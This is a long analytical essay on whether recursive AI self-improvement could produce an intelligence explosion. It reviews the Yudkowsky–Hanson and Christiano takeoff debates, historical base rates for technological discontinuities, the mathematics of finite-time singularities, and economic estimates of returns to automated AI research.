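The value of copying an AI researcher is disputed. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper online, a commenter objected that a thousand copies of one AI would lack the different ideas and training that a thousand researchers bring. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. A company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates, whereas each new Ava is as good as the first and can learn a new specialty. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed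 entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. The objection seems right for research that depends on disagreement but less relevant to running thousands of routine experiments.

Chalmers also qualifies his conclusion, which holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. *Situational* defeaters include wars, disasters and shortages of energy or money. *Motivational* defeaters include a decision by people not to build such systems, active prevention by governments, and AI systems that don't want successors. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. If Altman and Brockman acted on their statement that they would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of the future, their decision would be a motivational defeater.

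Competition makes such restraint difficult. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because that would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

### Yudkowsky's case from evolution

None of this requires a jump. Forty-nine improvements of 10% each make a smooth curve, however quickly they follow one another. Forecasters who expect a jump need a reason to think that a small change in how a system works can make a very large difference to what it can do.

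Yudkowsky looks for that reason in human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking power a mind gains when it uses what it has to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout. Natural selection produced the difference in several million years, which is quick for evolution. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so brains would probably have stopped growing if each increase in size had brought much less benefit than the one before. They kept growing, and humans went on to develop writing, cities and rockets.

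Yudkowsky infers from this that returns don't fall off sharply on the way to human intelligence, and that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. Unlike early humans, who couldn't redesign their own brains, an AI could also redesign itself, which would add a feedback loop that evolution lacked.

The evidence has a selection effect like the one Shulman and Bostrom described, as Yudkowsky himself discusses. A lineage that ran into diminishing returns would not have produced anyone to write about it, so the human record may make increasing intelligence look easier than it is.

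### Hanson's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and a book later collected the exchange. Early in the debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools all help improve one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can take over much of the world economy. Hanson argued that tools have helped improve other tools throughout history, but that the gains usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three cases in which such gains had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

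His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. Engelbart was right about how important such tools would become, but his ideas spread through a whole industry and his team never pulled far ahead.

Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which many groups make and then sell, copy and combine. He saw a capable mind as largely an accumulation of useful knowledge and methods, too much for any one team to produce alone. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds could matter more. His example was that humans overtook chimpanzees because their minds were designed differently, in a way chimpanzees couldn't copy or buy, and not because humans accumulated more chimpanzee knowledge.

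Near the start of the debate, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. They also argued about who would benefit from such a change, which is a separate question from how sudden it would be, because a whole industry could jump together and one company could pull ahead gradually.

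### Christiano's slightly worse version

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, took up the gradualist side with an argument that doesn't depend on how minds work:

- Many people will be trying to build very powerful AI.
- A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build. It might be slower, more expensive or less reliable.
- Somebody will therefore build slightly worse AI before anybody builds the very powerful kind.
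- Slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power.

If this is right, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Christiano also applies the argument to self-improvement, and expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

He accepts nuclear weapons as an exception, but one with unusual causes. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence could have similar thresholds.

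Christiano also answers the evolutionary case. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so it is unsurprising that fairly small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain brought large gains in both. AI companies, by contrast, constantly try to make their systems useful, so they will usually have taken the easy gains already. This last claim holds only if developers know where the easy gains are.

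There could still be a large gain that nobody has thought to look for. Even Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### What older technologies did

Christiano's argument implies that large jumps should be rare in technologies that people are working hard to improve. AI Impacts tested this against history in work that ran from at least 2015 to 2019. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019) describes how the researchers collected data on a technology, extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented.

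Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly and abruptly added more than a century of progress on some measure, and another five added between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, also counts 53 events with smaller or less certain jumps. The ten large ones were:

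| Event | Year | Measure that jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic |
| First lasting transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object |
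| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1958 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

Some of these jumps, such as the ship and the bridge, came from building something familiar on a much larger scale. Others, such as the telegraph and the atomic bomb, came from a different technology or physical process. Many of the measures are narrow, and a jump in one didn't always change much else. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure as a passenger ship, though it later laid the 1866 cable.

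Ten large jumps in 37 trends is a high rate, but the trends were not a random sample. *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains that AI Impacts mostly started with cases people had suggested because they looked discontinuous. The same post includes a broader survey of 50 technologies, which found 12 with big discontinuities. If closer study confirmed a third of those, about 4 in 50, or 8%, would have a large and robust jump, and the post suggests that even 8% may be too high.

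AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that someone without special knowledge of the technology should consider a jump at human-level AI quite unlikely. The group found the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, but did not rule them out.

This base rate is evidence against the view that technology normally advances in jumps. It is less useful for judging how dangerous a jump in AI would be, because it measures a jump by the years of earlier progress it equals. If an AI capability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A sudden eightfold improvement would count as a jump of only one year, but it could still matter enormously. AI Impacts also left out cases in which a measure first rises from zero, which include the kind Yudkowsky has in mind, where a machine gains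 an ability that no machine had before.

### Language models since 2020

Language models are the best test so far, and most of the evidence from them favors the gradualists. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Worse models came before better ones, as Christiano expected, and rival companies have usually matched a leading model within months. Thorstad doubted that a system would suddenly become superintelligent by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Developers have in effect tried this by training models on a large share of all digitized text, and the models gained broad abilities over several generations.

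Particular abilities have improved less smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with about a thirteenth as many parameters got only about half right. Researchers call abilities that appear abruptly as models grow *emergent*. Thorstad accepts that emergence happens, but says nobody has shown how this supports a substantial probability of superintelligence.

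Part of the abruptness comes from scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady improvement in each step therefore looks like a leap in the final score. The leap still matters, because a customer who needs all ten steps would get little use from the 70% model and a lot from the 98% one. Smooth progress on developers' measures can thus produce sudden changes in what people can use AI for, which is much of what Yudkowsky has argued.

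Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected AI like today's models. Hanson thought simulated brains were more likely to come first, and Yudkowsky expected researchers to design a mind more directly. Today's models partly support both of their views of progress. The models learned from an enormous amount of human knowledge, and their developers made many small improvements, much as Hanson's account suggests. But one general method now handles translation, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a powerful general design can replace many specialized ones.

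The record of AI progress provides much less evidence about a jump caused by self-improvement, because people directed almost all of the research behind that progress. AI completes a growing share of Anthropic's research with little supervision, so the mediocre self-improvers that Christiano predicted now exist. Yudkowsky's strongest claim is about what happens once such systems no longer need people to choose the goals and check the results, and no company had reached that point by August.

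## When accelerating growth becomes a mathematical singularity

If AI systems run their own research, each gain in capability affects how quickly the next one comes. Modellers usually describe this with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ᵖ

*A* is a measure of AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it improves, and *k* sets the general pace. The growth exponent *p* determines how much a more capable AI speeds up further improvement. Doubling capability multiplies the rate of improvement by about 1.4 if *p* is 0.5, by 2 if *p* is 1, and by about 2.8 if *p* is 1.5.

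If capability starts at 1, the solutions are:

- for *p* = 1, *A* = e^(*kt*), which is ordinary exponential growth;
- for any other *p*, *A* = [1 + (1 − *p*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is between 0 and 1, the bracket keeps growing and capability rises as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth. When *p* is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at time 1/((*p* − 1)*k*). Its exponent is then negative, so capability goes to infinity at that moment. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With *k* = 1 per year, the three cases look like this:

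| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The doubling times explain the difference. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes 8.3 months. With *p* = 0.5, the first takes 10 months, the second 14 and the third 20. With *p* = 1.5, the first three take 7, 5 and 3.5 months, and later doublings keep shrinking fast enough that infinitely many fit into exactly two years.

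An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that an exponent of 1 + 1/*n* leads to a singularity at time *n*. With *p* = 1.01 and the same starting values, capability would become infinite in year 100. In an earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he had assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He admitted that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. To his surprise, the singularity remained when he assumed only that total computing power grows with the square of knowledge.

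In recent models of AI research, *p* comes from economics. Progress depends on research labor raised to a power λ (lambda), and on the existing level of technology raised to the power 1 − β (beta). λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β is larger the faster new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *A* is the efficiency of its software, then doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labor therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and the two powers add up to *p* = 1 + λ − β.

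Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort, so *r* is above 1 exactly when *p* is. Whether real AI research meets this condition is an empirical question.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In this equation, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a peculiarity of raising *A* to a power. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, replaces *A*ᵖ with any function *f*(*A*) that stays above zero, and asks how long capability takes to reach infinity. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the total time is

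*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity.

If this sum is finite, there is a singularity at *t*\*. For *f*(*A*) = *A*¹·⁵ and a starting level of 1, the sum is 2, as in the table. For *f*(*A*) = *A*, which gives exponential growth, the sum is infinite, so *A* never reaches infinity. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition. Mathematicians call it the Osgood condition, as does *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025).

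Some functions grow faster than *A* but still fail the test. Ord's main example is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*. If capability starts at 10 and time is in years, capability squares about every eight months, going from 10 to 100, 10,000, and then 100 million. After seven years it is a number with about a thousand zeros. This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but capability is still finite at every date.

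Kurzweil thought that technology followed this kind of curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he reported that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year since. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) derives a double exponential in two ways. In one, knowledge speeds up its own growth while the resources for computing grow exponentially and independently. In the other, knowledge works like a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, which produces a term of the form *A* log *A*. Kurzweil knew that any exponent above 1 would lead to a singularity, but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

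Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questions the derivation from growing resources. If more knowledge also made the economy grow faster, and so provided more computers, Kurzweil's equations would produce a singularity. The result is also sensitive to the logarithm, because Moravec found that squaring it brings the singularity back. Ord thinks *A* log *A* is plausible if, for example, each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows. He adds that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily prevent this. This case would be of little interest if it were the only way to get very fast growth without a singularity.

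### A loop made of separate steps

Ord's stronger argument is that real feedback takes time. An AI system has to design a successor, and developers have to train and test that successor, before it can contribute anything. Capability therefore rises in steps, whereas in the equations above it feeds back on itself at every instant.

Suppose *p* = 2, *k* = 1 per year and capability starts at 1. If the feedback is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one year. If instead each system adds the square of its capability once a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and in year 10 it has 209 digits. This growth is double exponential, but it can't become infinite because by any date the loop has completed a finite number of steps, each with a finite gain. The same would be true if the steps were finite but grew much faster.

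A singularity therefore requires the generation time, Ord's term for the length of one trip around the loop, to shrink. But it can shrink forever and still not shrink fast enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, a trillion take about 28, and the total grows without limit. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many generations fit within two years.

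Under Ord's Singularity Theorem, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Very large gains therefore can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many ever shorter steps.

Under the theorem, a growth path without a singularity can be far more alarming to live through than one with a singularity. Suppose a loop's generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each system multiplies its capability *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Starting from 1, capability has 620 digits after four generations, or about two years, but this loop never reaches a singularity. In a second loop, the *n*th generation lasts 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This loop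 reaches a singularity a little after year 100, though in year 100 its capability is still only about 500 times its starting level.

The generation time is also different from the doubling time. Suppose every generation takes six months, and capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and grows sixteenfold in the third. The doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks. It could keep falling toward zero without causing a singularity, because each generation still takes six months.

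*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a delay in another way, by making improvement at each moment depend on capability at some earlier time. Any fixed delay, however short, also prevents a singularity in these models and leaves double exponential growth.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The best-known example of a loop that does speed up enough comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ord presents it in a simplified form. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on these computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes half a year. The total is

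2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years,

and at the end of year 4 computing speed is infinite.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's own model was more gradual. He assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years with the existing number of computer scientists, and proportionally faster as AI added to their number. The date of the singularity then depended on spending, though less than proportionally. If a year's budget could buy enough computers, at the starting price, to match the whole human computer science community, the model reached infinity in a little under five years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22.

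Chips can't keep improving on this schedule. Each doubling has taken more researchers and more money than the last, and factories need time to produce a new generation of chips. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth takes a month instead of three weeks, and every later one also takes a month.

| Computing speed, compared with the start | Time with no minimum | Time with a one-month minimum |
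|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 32 times | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 64 times | 47.25 months | 47.5 months |
| 1,024 times | 47.95 months | 51.5 months |
| About 1 million times | 47.99995 months | 61.5 months |
| About 1 billion times | Just under 48 months | 71.5 months |

With the minimum, growth settles into an exponential that multiplies speed by 4,096 every year, so there is no singularity. But for almost four years, nobody could have told the two cases apart by measuring computing speed. The growth is exponential because each step doubles the speed. If each step added a fixed amount, growth would become linear under the same minimum.

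Chance makes the date of a singularity even harder to forecast. Li and colleagues model improvements as arriving at random, but more often as capability rises. This doesn't change the threshold for a singularity, but it replaces the single date with a range of possible dates. If Solomonoff's doublings took random times, drawn from the distribution Li and colleagues use, with averages of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, the singularity would still come after four years on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 years. After five doublings, the average remaining wait would be six weeks, with a standard deviation of nearly four. The uncertainty shrinks only as fast as the wait, so forecasters would not get proportionally better at predicting the date as it approached.

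### Why modellers don't expect infinity

Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near them. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues take the same view of the infinity in their own model. Solomonoff expected the effective number of computer scientists to grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years, rather than infinitely. He compared this to presenting humanity with relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics and digital computers in a single year.

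A forecast of world population shows the risk of taking such dates literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with a singularity to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues pointed out that world population was still finite. Sandberg notes that population stopped following the curve around 1970, though several researchers had found that the curve fitted the earlier data well.

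Sandberg thinks some economists go too far when they conclude that a model with a singularity must be wrong and choose equations that can't have one. Physicists' equations for gravity also contain infinities, and physicists still use them because they work well everywhere else. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the period before the singularity, and would treat the singularity as a sign that something missing from the model will take over. This seems right, but it means the model has the least support near the singularity, where its predictions are most dramatic.

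Ord discusses two kinds of limit that could constrain growth, one of which is a ceiling on capability. Today's chips or neural networks may have a maximum performance well below what physics allows. AI systems may lack training data on some subjects, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. An explosion could therefore end far short of the greatest possible intelligence.

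The other limit, which Ord considers particularly likely, is a minimum generation time. An AI can, within seconds, rewrite the software that guides its work, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the way developers train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but probably not to zero.

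If each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion, Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could go through these stages:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
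4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes both limits in one model. Its recursive reproduction number is the ratio of how much an improvement helps later research to how much harder further progress has become. When the ratio is above 1, improvements build on one another, as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. If the ratio is 1.5 and a development cycle lasts six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers and chips a company adds. The ratio also falls as research gets harder. In the paper's reference scenario, if the benefit to later research stayed constant and the ratio started at 4, it would drop to 1 three-quarters of the way to the limit of what is achievable, ending the self-amplifying phase.

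These limits make it difficult to recognize an explosion while it is happening. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year, yet it would never become infinite. Whether a process has a singularity depends on its whole future course, so Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the equation. He suggests governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

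Progress could be dangerously fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, but the growth curve would keep the same shape.

### Explosions in efficiency and in intelligence

All these equations leave open what *A* measures. In models from economics, it is usually efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given number of chips can do. Ord therefore says that these models describe an efficiency or labor explosion, and that an intelligence explosion still needs a model. If *A* rose a millionfold, a company could run a million times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each would be no more capable than before.

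That could still matter enormously. Ord treats it as roughly a minimum estimate, because such a workforce could also try to make AI more intelligent, and presumably would where this brought larger gains. But Vinge's doubt about the very fast dog applies here, since more thinking may not substitute for better thinking. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not produce excellent work in fields with no clear way to score results.

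When intelligence is measured directly, the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, as it can with chess ratings. Ord finds that a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale than exponential growth is. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so researchers using either scale will agree on whether there is a singularity. They may still disagree about whether growth before that date was faster than exponential.

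Other changes of scale can remove a singularity. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in a million, and at some date stops making mistakes. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity on that date, but the success rate has only gone from 99% to 100%. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to show that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates.

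METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon could reliably complete the kinds of task METR tests, however long they were. It could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system could be much more capable even at the tested skills. Ord also doubts that rising time horizons alone would cause generation times to collapse, because time horizons measure how long a task an AI can handle, not how quickly it works.

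## Whether automated AI research would outrun diminishing returns

More efficient AI software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but each further improvement is usually harder to find. Whether automated research would speed up or slow down depends on which effect is larger.

### The research equation

Economists usually study this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

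d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is the amount of research and δ (delta) sets the general pace.

λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 52% faster, and going ten times faster takes 46 times as many researchers.

Developers have already made some of the easier discoveries, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate the same researchers can achieve by 24%.

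Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β because new ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient, and the time they take depends on β:

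| β | *r* | Growth exponent *p* = 1 + λ − β | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |

In the top row, the doublings would reach infinity after 46 months if there were no minimum time for each doubling, but Ord expects that there is one.

The value of *r* gives the direction of change but not its speed. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, *r* would still be 1.5, but *p* would be only 1.1 and the ten doublings would take 45 months. An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress, because the starting pace also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. If the loop in the bottom row started ten times faster, each doubling would still take longer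 than the one before, but the loop would complete all ten in 12 months, well ahead of the accelerating loop in the top row.

### What past research implies about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

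The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that Bloom's team found a similar pattern everywhere it looked. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of the workforce, and chip density doubled some twenty times over the same decades, which makes *r* roughly 5. Chips therefore easily pass the test for acceleration, even though they are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip progress still didn't explode, because people do most of the research and denser chips don't increase the number of people.

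For AI software the estimates are lower and much less certain. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how quickly software improved in several domains with how quickly research inputs grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for different subfields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli sets these beside his own estimate, one for computer vision by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

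| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

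Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, whose central values run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. They conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but acknowledge that the data are limited and the model is highly simplified.

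All of this evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research and had more computing power every year. In an explosion driven by software alone, AI would do the research without gaining computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would make the loop stall.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

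Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, which is not how most people use the word.

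In his model, a 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). A software intelligence explosion requires both of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β is above 1.
- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) is above 1.

σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for a lack of work on another. At zero it can't make up for it at all. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

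The efficiency condition is necessary because learning new tasks doesn't enlarge an AI workforce. If a company's chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and its AI learns to do every research task but still needs as much compute to run, the same 1,000 workers are spread over more tasks. The company eventually can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

The capability condition rules out the opposite case, in which AI keeps getting cheaper but can't learn the remaining tasks. If people have to do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labor can't raise research output above about six times what they would produce alone. If they have to do only a tenth, the limit is about 370 times. The limit has to keep rising for progress to keep accelerating. Long-run progress depends on the slower kind of improvement, so a very high score on one condition can't make up for a low score on the other.

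Tadepalli estimates the capability figure at 3.45. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than larger training runs. He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

The 60% comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. With Tadepalli's least favorable fit to the task lengths, the capability figure would fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero would lower it about as much, and making both changes would lower it to about 0.5. The condition therefore looks likely to hold, but this depends on research tasks that take weeks or months, for which he has no measurements.

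The efficiency figure is only 1.07. Each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and it has to be at least 2 times to pay for the next doubling. Tadepalli combined four measurements, giving half the weight to the price of running models and a sixth to each of the others. Dividing each one by his estimate of how fast research effort has grown, about 2.4-fold a year, shows how much they disagree:

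| Measurement | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Training gains that don't depend on the size of the model | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

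The bottom row comes from researchers who retrained old models with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the gains came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, much of the efficiency progress shown in the other rows might stop when the stock of chips stops growing.

The combined figure is about 2.5 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match the early language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is a similar pace.

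The growth of research effort is just as open to dispute, and the choice of what to count can decide the answer by itself. The 2.4-fold figure is for staff at the leading companies. If the computing power used for experiments also counts, total effort grows faster and *r* falls to 0.8. If one instead counts research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number grows by only about 23% a year, *r* rises to about 4.4.

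To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability was sufficient in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and old to support such an estimate.

His more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In his central case, lowering the efficiency figure by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

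The model leaves out computing power for experiments and has people always keeping some share of the tasks. An AI with better judgment than any person about which research to pursue would be represented only as more efficient, so the model does not cover an explosion driven by superhuman judgment.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, expects AI to keep improving very rapidly compared with other technologies, and eventually to improve itself without human help. But he doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen any time soon. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

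He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model of the loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. For example, if 1% better algorithms made AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI found improvements 0.4% faster, the loop would have a strength of 0.2. The loop's strength has to exceed β to sustain an acceleration. If β were 0.4, this loop's strength would be half that threshold.

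Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much smaller shortfall from their own data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. They estimate that each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%. By Epoch's rule of thumb, five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so each doubling would have to roughly double research productivity. So far, each doubling has raised productivity by a little over half.

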